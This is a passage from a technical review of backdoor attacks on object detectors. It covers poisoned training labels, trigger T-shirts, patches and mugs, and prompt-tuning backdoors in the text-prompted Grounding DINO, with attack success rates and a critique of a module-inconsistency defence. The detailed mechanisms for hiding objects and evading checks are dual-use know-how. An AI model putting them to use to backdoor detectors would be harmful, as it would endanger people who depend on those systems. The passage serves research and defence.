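With both changes, the average ASR rose to 94%. The lowest rate in any video was 83%, and the rate in the two crowded indoor videos was 100%. Clean mAP was 79.78, compared with 79.81 for a clean detector. An attacker who controls training can therefore backdoor Faster R-CNN with about as few poisoned frames as a one-stage detector needs.

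The experiment gives less evidence about why poisoning alone had failed, because Ma and colleagues report the two changes only in combination and also kept poisoned and clean images in separate batches. The feature loss, which doesn't involve the RPN's anchors, might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

### How often the loss includes the person

Ma and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's resistance to the backdoor to how its region proposal network (RPN) samples anchors during training. When the person wearing the trigger has no labelled box, the anchors on that person count as background. The RPN trains on only a random selection of background anchors, so it often skips that person.

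Ren and colleagues report that an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. During training, the RPN ignores those that cross the edge of the image, which leaves about 6,000. It samples 256 of these, up to 128 of them object anchors and the rest background, and averages the classification loss over the sample.

Suppose the person's box is 80 by 200 pixels, centred on an anchor position and well away from other objects. With the box in the annotations, three anchors have an IoU above 0.7 and are labelled as object: the tall anchor at the centre and its neighbours 16 pixels above and below. Another 87 have an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss ignores them. If the attacker deletes the box, all 90 become background. Nearly all of the 256 sampled anchors are background, so each of the 90 has about a 256 in 6,000 (4.3%) chance of entering the loss on a given pass. On average,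 about four of them enter per pass, but the sample includes at least one of the three best-fitting anchors in only about one pass in eight.

This is less of an obstacle than it seems. A sampled anchor has a weight of 1/256, so its average weight over many passes is

$$\frac{256}{6{,}000} \times \frac{1}{256} = \frac{1}{6{,}000}$$

On average, an anchor has the same weight under random sampling as it would if the RPN used all 6,000 anchors on every pass and averaged their losses. Sampling makes the wearer's contribution to the background loss irregular, but doesn't reduce its average share.

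High-scoring mistakes also have more effect on training, as they do in YOLOv3. The RPN's logarithmic loss pushes down a background anchor's score in proportion to the score itself, so an anchor that gives the wearer an object score of 0.9 is pushed 45 times as hard as one that gives a patch of road 0.02. Over 100 passes through 552 frames like this one, the sampler would draw the three best-fitting anchors about 7,000 times.

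The attacker's main disadvantage is that the sampler favours anchors on people who have boxes. These object anchors seldom fill the 128 places reserved for them, so the sampler normally takes all of them on every pass. Each best-fitting anchor on a person in a grey shirt, who has a box, gets an average weight of 1/256, compared with 1/6,000 for the same anchor on the wearer of the blue shirt, who has none. The weighting therefore favours treating people as objects by about 23 to 1. The one-stage detectors in the T-shirt study have no such sampling step.

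A factor of 23 seems too small to explain the gap between 14% and 98%. Dividing the 552 poisoned frames by 23 leaves the equivalent of 24, and in *TransCAB*, 20 poisoned images gave an ASR of about 92% on YOLOv4. A network should also learn at least as much from 552 varied frames, each used occasionally, as from 24 frames used constantly. By this estimate, Faster R-CNN should have learned the backdoor much better than it did, although the comparison is crude because the detectors differ in many other ways.

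### What the classification head learns

Sampling in the RPN also does not explain the head's behavior. If the RPN learns little from the missing box, it keeps proposing regions around the T-shirt wearer, and the head then trains on those proposals as background.

Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, made the same argument about boxes that annotators accidentally omit. They agree with Ma and colleagues about the RPN. Its small random sample of background anchors is unlikely to contain a well-framed object, and training it with missing labels did not significantly change the detector's performance. They expected missing boxes to matter more in the head, which trains on far fewer regions, many of which contain objects.

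Ren and colleagues' RPN passes about 2,000 proposals to the head during training. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) describes a default configuration that samples 512 of them, with one object region for every three background regions. At least 384 of the samples are therefore background, and each background proposal enters the loss on about a fifth to a quarter of passes. If five proposals cover the trigger wearer, at least one of them enters on roughly two passes out of three. The head still favors people with boxes, but only by about four or five to one.

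To measure the effect of missing labels, Wu and colleagues deleted boxes at random from PASCAL VOC and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. With 30% of the boxes gone, mAP fell from 81.3 to 76.8. When they repeated the training but left proposals on the unlabelled objects out of the loss, mAP was 79.3. The wrong background labels therefore lowered mAP by about 2.5 points, and by 5.4 points when half of the boxes were missing. The detector still scored unlabelled objects higher than empty background, although lower than before.

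These losses are fairly small, but the experiment is only partly comparable to a backdoor. Nothing in the photographs indicated which objects would lack a box, so the network had no rule to learn. In the T-shirt attack, the shirt predicts a missing box almost perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that missing boxes strongly affect one-stage detectors. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020) reports that RetinaNet's accuracy drops significantly as the number of missing annotations grows. RetinaNet uses focal loss, and Wu and colleagues had warned that focal loss would give unlabelled objects large, incorrect gradients because the detector scores these objects highly.

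The way the head samples background regions could matter more than anything in the RPN. Faster R-CNN took its head from Fast R-CNN. According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), Fast R-CNN accepts a region as background only if its highest IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.1 and below 0.5, in order to concentrate on difficult background near real objects. If a T-shirt wearer whose box was deleted stands apart from everything else, proposals on the wearer have an IoU of 0 with every remaining box. They count as neither object nor background, so the head never trains on them and learns nothing from the deleted box. Only a wearer who overlaps an annotated neighbour could contribute to the head's training.

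Not all versions of Faster R-CNN use this lower limit, and Ma and colleagues don't state which rule they used. If their code did include it, this setting could explain most of the resistance. Wu and colleagues tested a similar restriction as a remedy for missing boxes. It raised mAP from 69.1 to 71.4 when half of the boxes were missing, but lowered it from 76.8 to 74.7 when 30% were. Ignoring distant background protects the detector from wrong labels there, but also discards many correct ones.

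Pretraining is a weaker explanation for the resistance. Ren and colleagues start from a backbone trained to classify images, and a different starting point could change how quickly a detector learns a backdoor. In the T-shirt study, however, CenterNet also started from a classification backbone, and the attack succeeded on it. The starting weights therefore can't explain the resistance by themselves, though they could still interact with the two-stage design.

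Dunnett and colleagues' attack in *BadDet+* gives further reason to look at the head. In Faster R-CNN only the head produces class scores, so the attack's penalty on the true class acts on the head and the backbone features that feed it. The attack doesn't change how the RPN samples anchors, yet its disappearance ASR on COCO was 98%. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half of the training images, far more than Ma and colleagues did, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the high rate shows that an attacker can make objects disappear without correcting the RPN's sampling.

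To test this directly, one could record the RPN's object score and the head's "person" score for the T-shirt wearer in each frame, using Ma and colleagues' poisoned Faster R-CNN. One could also retrain the model with the wearer's anchors always in the RPN's sample and everything else unchanged. If the ASR then stayed near 14%, the sampling explanation would be wrong.

### Studies in which poisoning alone worked

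In *Dangerous Cloak*, the first version of the T-shirt study, Ma and colleagues wrote that Faster R-CNN "cannot be backdoored merely through data poisoning". The 2025 version claims only that Faster R-CNN is more resistant, which fits the other evidence better.

Chan and colleagues had already made people disappear from Faster R-CNN's detections by poisoning the training data alone. They pasted a small, half-transparent chessboard onto people in 20% of the training images and deleted those people's boxes. The ASR was 67% on PASCAL VOC and 80% on COCO, compared with 55% and 57% for YOLOv3, so the two-stage detector was more vulnerable. Clean detectors lost fewer than 5% of the people when the same patch was added, which rules out occlusion as the main cause. Chan and colleagues counted a person as missing once the score fell below 0.5, but more than 80% of the missing people had scores below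 0.15, so most of the disappearances were not borderline.

The poisoning rate was different in the T-shirt study, at between 3% and 4%. If training favours people with boxes, an attacker should need to leave a larger share of people unboxed. However, when Chan and colleagues chose sheep instead of people and poisoned only 1% of the images, the ASR on Faster R-CNN was still 37%, against 4.7% for a clean detector. Sheep are much rarer than people in PASCAL VOC, so 1% of all images may have included a large share of the sheep. The proportion of triggered objects within the target class may therefore matter more than the proportion of poisoned images. In the T-shirt study, the training data also contained boxed examples of people, the most common class in the dataset.

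Chan and colleagues' trigger was also easier to learn, because they pasted the same pattern at the same size in training and testing, while a real shirt folds, turns and changes size with distance. But the one-stage detectors learned the real shirt from the same frames, so the trigger's difficulty alone can't explain why the attack failed on Faster R-CNN.

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) used a lower poisoning rate, 5%, and attacked objects of every class. They put a white patch in the middle of randomly chosen objects in COCO, covering 10% of each object's width and 10% of its height. They tested this attack, which shrinks annotated boxes to zero size, on the one-stage detector TOOD, Faster R-CNN, and Sparse R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that replaces the RPN with a small set of learned proposals.

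| Detector | Clean images, backdoored detector (mAP) | Triggered images, clean detector (mAP) | Triggered images, backdoored detector (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

The patch alone did little harm to clean detectors, and backdoored detectors lost at most one point on clean images. On triggered images, mAP fell by more than two thirds for Faster R-CNN and even further for Sparse R-CNN, while the one-stage detector kept the highest score. Three other trigger patterns gave similar results on Faster R-CNN, with triggered mAP between 8.8 and 10.4. Luo and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, and showed images in which Sparse R-CNN missed the objects, but did not give a success rate for this test.

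As with FCOS, the low mAP doesn't mean that most objects disappeared. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on Faster R-CNN, triggered mAP was only 3.75, lower than the 10.6 in Luo and colleagues' original study, yet the ASR was 44%, so the detector still found more than half of the triggered objects. One can't convert the 10.6 into an ASR, but it is compatible with the detector still finding most of the objects.

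Dunnett and colleagues did not repeat Luo and colleagues' experiment exactly. Clean mAP on Faster R-CNN fell from 37.0 to 20.4 in their run, compared with a drop of half a point in Luo and colleagues' experiment. They also describe 25% as the original poisoning rate, although Luo and colleagues give 5%. The zero-sized boxes may be another source of variation. A box with no area has an IoU of 0 with every anchor, so there is no best-fitting anchor to assign to it, and the outcome depends on how the program handles that case.

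The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the disagreement with Ma and colleagues. An ASR of 44% is still three times the average in the T-shirt videos, and Chan and colleagues counted missing objects directly and found even more. Faster R-CNN can learn from poisoned data alone to make objects disappear. It failed to do so reliably with a few hundred frames of a real T-shirt, probably in part because training preferentially samples annotated objects, and perhaps also because of the head's rule for background regions.

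### Checking whether the two stages agree

If poisoning affects the head more than the RPN, the two should disagree about a triggered object. Zhang, Liang and Li (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, built a defence on this idea, which they call module inconsistency analysis. For proposal $i$, they compute

$$s_i = \lVert r_i - p_i \rVert_1$$

where $r_i$ is the classification score from the RPN and $p_i$ is the one from the head. They discard small differences, average the rest, and report a backdoor if the average exceeds a threshold.

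If the RPN gives a proposal on the T-shirt wearer an object score of 0.95 and the head gives it a "person" score of 0.05, the difference is 0.90. For a person in a grey shirt, the scores might be 0.95 and 0.90, and the difference of 0.05 would be small enough to ignore. The two scores can also differ widely in a clean detector, because the RPN proposes many regions that the head rightly rejects, so the method needs a threshold well above zero.

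Zhang, Liang and Li tested it on four detectors, using Luo and colleagues' attack at a poisoning rate of 5%. The detectors were the basic Faster R-CNN, a version with a feature pyramid (feature maps at several resolutions), Mask R-CNN, which also outlines objects, and Double-Head R-CNN, which classifies and locates objects in separate branches. They trained clean and backdoored versions of each from five random starting points and set the threshold at 0.58.

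| Detector | Average disagreement, clean | Average disagreement, backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The threshold separates the clean and backdoored averages in all four pairs. The backdoored averages are higher, which fits the idea that the RPN still proposes objects that the head has learned to reject. But the margins are narrow, with the highest clean average 0.03 below the threshold and the lowest backdoored average 0.03 above it. Without figures for the spread between the five runs, it is hard to know how often a single detector would be misclassified.

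A more practical difficulty is that the algorithm computes the disagreement on images that contain the trigger. Zhang, Liang and Li describe a defender who has downloaded a detector and has only a small set of clean images. Such a defender doesn't know the trigger and would need another way to find or guess it before running the test as specified.

To repair a detector, they identify the module with the highest average inconsistency, reset its parameters to random values, and fine-tune the whole detector on clean images with random flips and colour distortions. It isn't entirely clear how they identify the module, since the score measures the difference between the RPN and the head and can't by itself show which of the two is at fault.

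| Detector | Triggered mAP before | Triggered mAP, fine-tuning only | Triggered mAP, reset and fine-tuning | Clean mAP before | Clean mAP, reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 | 16.4 | 30.1 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 31.8 |

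Resetting the module roughly doubled the triggered mAP compared with fine-tuning alone. In the version with a feature pyramid, the triggered mAP reached 26.2 even without the flips and distortions, so most of the gain probably comes from the reset. If the module was the head, this would be good evidence that poisoning had put most of the backdoor there.

The repair lowers clean accuracy by more than Zhang, Liang and Li suggest. They put the loss at less than 4%, but clean mAP fell by between 5.2 and 7.6 points from its level before the repair. Their figure makes more sense as a comparison with plain fine-tuning, which also reduced clean accuracy. In all four cases, the repaired detectors also have exactly the same mAP on triggered and clean images, which Zhang, Liang and Li take as a sign that the backdoor has gone. This is surprising because the patch covers part of each object and lowered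 the mAP of Luo and colleagues' clean Faster R-CNN by about two points. Zhang and colleagues measured the repair only by mAP, so it is unknown how many objects reappeared.

The method also assumes that the backdoor is mainly in one module. This is plausible when the attacker can only poison data, the case that Zhang, Liang and Li set out to address, but much less plausible when the attacker controls training, as in Ma and colleagues' attack. Their feature loss changes the backbone, which supplies features to both stages, and their relabelled anchors change the RPN. If both stages give the T-shirt wearer a low score, there is no disagreement to detect. Resetting the head would not directly remove this backdoor either, because the altered backbone would still represent the wearer as a blank rectangle until fine-tuning changed it.

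## Transformer detectors: triggers in attention and object queries

When an attacker deletes a box from the annotations, the training targets that change in DETR belong to object queries instead of anchors or grid positions. Carion and colleagues use 100 queries. In the street photograph, three of them normally match the car, the bicycle and the person in the blue T-shirt, and the other 97 have the target "no object". Deleting the person's box leaves two matched queries and 98 with the target "no object". The poisoned annotation therefore changes the target of one query, compared with about nine positions in FCOS and 90 anchors in the RPN of Faster R-CNN.

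The query that detected the person is matched to "no object" rather than to another object. Suppose it gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.02, and its box has an error of 0.9 relative to the bicycle's. Its matching cost for the bicycle, the box error minus the class probability, is 0.88. The query on the bicycle itself, with a probability of 0.8 and a box error of 0.2, has a cost of −0.6, so it is matched to the bicycle. The matching cost for "no object" is the same whatever a query predicts, so the person's query is assigned to "no object" by default, however confident its detection was.

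Training this one query to output "no object" may not hide the person, because several queries can usually detect the same object. In a normally trained DETR, these queries suppress each other's duplicates. Carion and colleagues found that NMS improves the output of the first decoder layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information, but no longer helps in the last layers. If the best query stops detecting the person, it may no longer suppress a second query, which may then detect the person instead. That query has no match either, so the loss pushes it towards "no object" too, along with any other query that takes over. DETR also computes the loss after every decoder layer, so each training pass applies this correction at all six layers of the standard model.

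DETR's loss gives "no object" a tenth of the normal weight, so the wearer's query affects training less than a query on someone whose box is still there. If a person in a grey shirt and the wearer of the blue shirt both have a "person" probability of 0.5, the loss pushes the raw "person" score up with a strength of 0.5 for the grey shirt and down with a strength of 0.05 for the blue one.

As long as the network can tell the shirts apart, the lower weight only slows the learning. The loss is still lowest when "person" is near 1 for grey shirts and near 0 for the blue one. The weight matters more when the trigger is hard to see. Suppose the network cannot tell the shirts apart beyond a certain distance, and half of the people beyond it have boxes. With equal weights, a "person" probability of 50% would minimize the loss for them. With DETR's weights, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%.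 DETR should therefore keep reporting a person when it cannot tell whether the trigger is present, which would make a backdoor less reliable at long range. This could be tested by training DETR on the same poisoned data with different weights and comparing the ASR.

How Carion and colleagues produce the final output also affects whether a person counts as missing. When a query's most likely class is "no object", they replace it with the second most likely class and keep that class's score, because this improves average precision by two points. If a query gives the wearer 0.7 for "no object" and 0.25 for "person", the detector still outputs a "person" box with a score of 0.25. A test that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would count the wearer as hidden, while average precision would count the box as a low-ranked detection.

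The T-shirt experiments did not include a transformer detector, but deleting boxes does work on this family. Dunnett and colleagues used this method to make about 97% of objects with a pasted trigger disappear from DINO's output. DINO has no separate "no object" class. It scores each class independently, and a query in effect produces no detection when all its scores are low.

Cheng and colleagues' background patches reached an ASR of only 50.7% on DETR, which may be partly because of how DETR learns background. Unlike YOLOv3's anchors, the positions in DETR's feature map have no training targets of their own. DETR instead trains its unmatched queries to predict "no object", and nothing in the loss ties that prediction to the patch. But the low ASR can't be a fixed limit of transformer detectors, because Dunnett and colleagues reached about 80% on DINO with a version of the attack that varies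 the size of the patches.

### How a trigger could affect a distant object

For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, DETR's backbone produces a grid of 20 by 20 positions, or 400 in all. The 80 by 200 pixel box of the person covers an area equal to about 16 of them. In the encoder, each position then collects information from all 400. The share that position $i$ takes from position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

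Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the features at the two positions, and their dot product measures how relevant $j$ is to $i$. If all 400 positions are equally relevant, each gets a share of 0.25%. If the exponent for one position is 6 higher than for the rest, that position gets about 50%, because $e^6$ is about 403. A network could learn to give a trigger high relevance to every position, so that a single position on a mug or sticker could supply half of what the encoder adds at a car on the far side of the image. The standard model has six encoder layers with eight attention heads each, and every head computes its own shares.

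The encoder's exchange of information across the image may matter even for a trigger on the object itself. Carion and colleagues found that a decoder query mostly attends to the extremities of its object, such as the head and legs. A T-shirt covers neither, so information about it would first have to reach the features at the head and legs. It could do so through the encoder or through the backbone, whose deeper layers combine information from large areas of the image. In ordinary detection, removing the encoder lowered average precision by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects.

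The formula allows a trigger to act from any position, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will respond to the trigger in every position. Attention by itself ignores position, so DETR adds a fixed positional encoding to the features from which it computes $q$ and $k$. The network can use that encoding to learn a rule that applies only to a patch in one particular place.

### A patch tied to its training position

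In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues measured what happens when the trigger moves. They trained DETR to label every object "person" whenever a small random patch was in the image, and in training they always put the patch in the top left corner. At test time they slid it across the 640 by 640 pixel image in steps of 50 pixels, which gave 12 positions in each direction and $n = 144$ in total, and averaged the ASR:

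$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{ASR}_i$$

TRE ("trigger radiating effect") is better described as position-averaged ASR. It was 5.9% for a 50-pixel patch, although a patch of this size had an ASR of up to 87% in the training corner. For patches of 10 to 40 pixels, it was about 4%. A patch that always worked at eight or nine of the 144 positions and never at the others would average about 5.9%. Some of the 5.9% may not come from the backdoor, since a clean detector also mistakes some objects for people, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often.

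Near the corner, the 50-pixel patch did much better, averaging about 83%. Liu and colleagues give the width of the region they tested as 80 pixels in one passage and 30 in another. The figures are compatible because a 50-pixel patch can move only 30 pixels inside an 80-pixel region. That shift is less than one 32-pixel step of DETR's feature map, so the patch still falls largely on the same few positions. Liu and colleagues call the result location-agnostic, but the success near the corner may come from the backbone's coarse grid, without any contribution from attention.

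The same geometry complicates their finding that larger patches radiate further. Within the 80-pixel region, the average rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel patch to 51.3% for a 50-pixel patch. But Liu and colleagues moved the small patch in steps of 5 pixels and the large one in steps of 2, which put the small patch more than twice as far from its training position. The difference might reflect distance more than size. They also don't explain why the 50-pixel patch scored 51.3% in this test and 83% in the other.

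Next, they trained DETR with the patch alternating between two positions. The average success rate over the whole image rose to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair of positions. Two separate effects of 5.9% would add up to only about 12%, so the network must have learned something about the patch that applies beyond either position. The backdoor still worked mostly near the training positions and remained hard to activate far from both.

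A trigger can affect objects far from it without working at every position. With the patch in its training corner, DETR mislabelled objects elsewhere in the image, so information about the patch reached them. When the patch was moved by more than a few dozen pixels, the attack mostly failed. Global attention alone therefore did not make the trigger work everywhere. The patch had appeared only in that corner during training, and the loss did not discourage the model from learning a rule that depended on both the patch's texture and its position.

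One could test whether the position codes are responsible by planting the backdoor in a DETR trained without them in the encoder. Carion and colleagues trained such a model, and it lost only 1.3 points of average precision. If the corner patch then worked over much more of the image, the codes would be a large part of the explanation. They may not be all of it, because a convolutional backbone can also pick up position from how it treats the image border.

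It is also unclear whether any of this is specific to transformers. Liu and colleagues say they analyze both a convolutional network and DETR, but they report no convolutional results in the main text or appendices. Chan and colleagues had already used a corner trigger to target every object in the image with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which have no global attention. A Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, trained on the same corner patch, would be the obvious comparison.

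The backdoor was sensitive to the patch's size as well as its position. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a 50-pixel patch in the corner and tested other patch sizes there. When the patch replaced the pixels beneath it, the ASR fell from 87% at 50 pixels to about 70% at 100 and below 10% at 10. When they added the patch to the image instead, so that the background showed through, the ASR was 76% at 50 pixels, about 30% at 100 and about 20% at 10. A 10-pixel patch covers a tenth of the area of one feature-map position, so little of it may survive in the features. A 100-pixel patch is easier to see than a 50-pixel one, so the ASR probably fell at that size because the network had learned the texture at one scale.

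A high ASR averaged over positions is evidence of a backdoor only if the detector still behaves normally on clean images. When Liu and colleagues added a very faint patch, the position-averaged ASR was high, but the detector correctly labeled only 40% to 60% of objects in clean images, compared with more than 90% for a clean detector. The patch was too weak for the network to learn, so training on the altered labels taught it to call many things "person" with or without a trigger.

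### A mug in varied positions

For the full attack, Liu and colleagues replaced the random patch with a mug. They photographed it from several angles and pasted the pictures into the training images at random positions and sizes. The attacker controls the training, and the poisoning rates are high: 30% of the images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. They compared the mug with a patch that stayed in the top left corner during training, for six attack goals:

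| Attack goal | Corner patch, tested in the corner: ASR (%) | Corner patch, averaged over positions (%) | Mug of 50 pixels, averaged over positions (%) | Mug of 70 pixels, averaged over positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes "person" | 85.2 | 4.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| Every object gets the next class in the list | 84.8 | 7.3 | 79.1 | 74.6 |
| Objects of one class disappear | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.4 | 91.5 |
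| All objects disappear | 96.7 | 16.2 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| False boxes of one class appear | 100 | 27.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| False boxes of any class appear | 100 | 58.3 | 96.9 | 95.7 |
| Average | 94.4 | 20.5 | 91.4 | 87.4 |

Both triggers worked well in the corner, but only the mug worked across the image. Most of the 71-point gap between the averages probably comes from the training positions, because the mug had appeared all over the training images and the patch had not. But Liu and colleagues changed position, size, viewing angle and the trigger itself together, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. The clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 72.2 for a clean detector. It stayed within about two points of this for five of the goals but fell to 64.4 for false boxes of any class.

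The rates for false boxes need some caution because Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector outputs at least one box that doesn't sufficiently overlap any real object. When the box can be of any class, an ordinary stray detection is enough, which may explain why the corner patch scored 58% even though it failed at most positions for the other goals. The definition for misclassification is also generous, since one mislabelled object makes the whole image a success. The disappearance goals are stricter because every targeted object in the image has to vanish.

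The dataset is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues say they used PASCAL VOC 2012 for the preliminary experiments and COCO, with about 118,000 training images, for the main ones, but several details suggest they used VOC throughout. They use VOC's class names "aeroplane" and "motorbike" rather than COCO's "airplane" and "motorcycle". Their clean DETR has an mAP of 53.8, well above the 42.0 that Carion and colleagues reported on COCO for the same backbone after much longer training. A pass through the training data took about 78 seconds on a single graphics card. On COCO, that would require processing more than 1,500 images per second, whereas Carion and colleagues' DETR processed 28 per second when only making predictions. VOC is much smaller, so the rates in the table are probably not comparable with results on COCO.

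All the tests Liu and colleagues describe used pictures of a mug digitally pasted into photographs, so they don't show whether a real mug in front of a camera would trigger the backdoor. They tested only two sizes, 50 and 70 pixels, whereas a real mug's width in the image shrinks to a fifth as it moves from one metre to five metres away. The experiments do show that an attacker who controls training can remove the backdoor's dependence on the trigger's position, at least for pasted triggers.

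*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan et al., 2024) avoids the question of trigger position by tiling a small, faint pattern over the whole image. A second network, trained together with the detector, generates the pattern for whichever effect the attacker wants. On VOC, the pattern removed all objects from DETR's output with an ASR of 96.6%, and objects of one chosen class with an ASR of 91.1%. On COCO, the rates were 94.9% and 55.5%, though the clean DETR had an mAP of only 25.2 there, so it was weakly trained. The ASR for removing all objects was between 96.5% and 99.9% for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on the two datasets, so a trigger that covers the whole image evidently doesn't need global attention to affect objects throughout it.

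### Detectors that find objects named in text

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of classes. The user types names such as "bus. car. truck.", and the detector finds those objects. Grounding DINO extends DINO in this way. One encoder processes the image, another processes the text, and a feature enhancer combines their outputs. The detector then uses the text to select its object queries. A query's score for "bus" is the similarity between the query and the word, so a backdoor can change the score by altering the representation of either one.

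Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, assume that a customer with a few hundred annotated photographs pays another company to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The company leaves the detector's original weights unchanged and trains prompts, which are extra inputs made of numbers rather than readable words. Fifty prompts go into every layer of the image encoder, and four go in front of each class name. The company also trains a small network that adjusts the text prompts to the image. Together these parts have about 0.2 million parameters. A dishonest company can train them on clean and triggered images at once, and Raj and Arora also optimize the trigger patch during this training. The patch starts at 20% of the object's width and height and shrinks to 10% for the last five of 15 training passes, when it covers 1% of the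 object's box.

They tested the attack on six small datasets and compared it with versions that train only the text prompts or only the image prompts. In the misclassification attack, a patch on an object such as a car or motorcycle should make the detector label it a "bus". In the disappearance attack, the detector should miss a bus that has the patch.

| Dataset | Misclassification ASR, text prompts only (%) | Misclassification ASR, image prompts only (%) | Misclassification ASR, both (%) | Disappearance, both: average precision without trigger | Disappearance, both: average precision with trigger |
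|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 8 | 64 | 79 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Aquarium | 7 | 82 | 88 | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Aerial drone | 28 | 63 | 83 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 15 | 45 | 75 | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| Thermal | 33 | 26 | 92 | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80.4 | 26.3 |

On clean images, the backdoored detectors were more accurate than the original Grounding DINO on all six datasets, so a customer who compared accuracy before and after would conclude that the company had improved the model. In the misclassification experiment, mAP rose from 61.5 to 64.9 on Vehicles and from 28.3 to 48.0 on Aquarium.

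The smallest datasets give little information. Mushrooms has 41 training images and five test images. In the appendices to an earlier version of the paper, Raj and Arora (2025) show a detector that confuses the two kinds of mushroom with or without the patch, so the 100% ASR on this dataset is not good evidence of a backdoor. Aerial drone has 52 training images and 15 test images, and the patch barely changed the average precision in the disappearance attack.

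The table gives average precision for disappearance because the ASR was uninformative, at 100% in almost every case. It was 100% even for the text-only prompts on Vehicles, where average precision was 78.6 with and without the trigger. This is probably because Raj and Arora count an object as missing if no correct box scores above 0.5. If a detector gives every bus a correct box with a score of 0.4, with or without the trigger, all of them count as missing, yet average precision stays high. Raj and Arora therefore call a disappearance attack successful only if the trigger at least halves average precision and average precision without the trigger exceeds that of the original model. By this rule, the attack with both kinds of prompt succeeded on five of the six datasets. The number of objects that vanished because of the patch is unknown.

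The backdoor depends mainly on the image prompts. When Raj and Arora trained prompts on clean data only, the text prompts adapted the detector slightly better, with an mAP of 66.8 on Vehicles compared with 64.0 for the image prompts. But when they tried to implant the backdoor with text prompts alone, the ASR on Vehicles never exceeded 13%, even after they tried five designs and then more prompts per class name. This makes sense because the patch is in the image, and most of these text prompts are the same for every photograph, so they can't respond to a patch that only some photographs contain. The small network that adjusts the prompts to the image could respond in principle, but it achieved little by itself.

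The text still matters for misclassification. When the user typed "buses" instead of "bus", the ASR on Vehicles fell from 79% to 71%. With "omnibus" it was 49%, and with "a bus" it was only 4%, while clean mAP dropped by two points. The backdoor had apparently tied the patch to one exact wording. Raj and Arora expect an attacker could overcome this by varying the class names during training, but they did not test this. Blanking out half of the image at random was a worse defence, since it left the ASR at 63% and cut clean mAP from 64.9 to 43.9.

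The same method can create false objects. The earlier version reports that a patch on a random part of the image produced a "bus" box of the intended size and location in 94.4% of cases. The attack transfers to GLIP, another detector that takes class names as text, with misclassification rates between 84% and 100%. GLIP has no object queries, so the attack doesn't depend on them.

### Locating the backdoor inside the transformer

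No study appears to have traced a detector's backdoor to particular object queries or attention heads. Liu and colleagues measure only DETR's outputs. Raj and Arora come closer, because they control which parts of the detector can change. With prompt training, the decoder and the module that selects the queries keep their original weights, so the backdoor has to work by altering the image and text features that reach them. When they instead trained only the feature enhancer, without prompts, the patch reduced average precision for buses from 84.2 to 1.1. A backdoor evidently doesn't need to change the decoder's weights, but neither result shows which parts of the detector would carry it if the attacker poisoned the data and all parts trained together.

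Research on vision transformers that classify whole images has gone further. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that maps of the image regions behind a decision clearly highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. According to *DetectViT* (2026), a visible local trigger draws all attention heads to the same spot, while a faint trigger spread over the image captures some heads completely and others only partly. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues used knowledge of the trigger to find a single direction in the network's activations that represents the trigger. They could strengthen or weaken the backdoor by changing the activations or weights along this direction.

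These findings may not carry over to detectors. A classifier gives one answer per image, so it can still give the attacker's answer if every head attends only to the trigger. A detector that hides the T-shirt wearer still has to report the car and the bicycle, which would be difficult if all its heads attended only to the shirt. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that activations around a trigger diminish and shift to distant regions, but it describes whole activation maps, not single heads or queries.

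A backdoor that hides people anywhere in the image is also unlikely to be in individual queries. Carion and colleagues found that each query specialises in certain areas and box sizes, though not strongly in classes. Different queries would detect a person as they walked across the street, so the backdoor would have to be present in all of them. A backdoor in the image features, or in the final layer that assigns classes for every query, would need only one rule.

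One can investigate this by reading off the complete set of boxes DETR predicts after each of its six decoder layers, since training applies the loss at every layer. If a backdoored DETR already fails to report the T-shirt wearer after the first layer, before the queries have exchanged information, the cause probably lies in the backbone, the encoder or the shared final layer. If the "person" box is present at first and fades in later layers, the backdoor may be using the mechanism that normally removes duplicates.

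## The same attacks run on all three families

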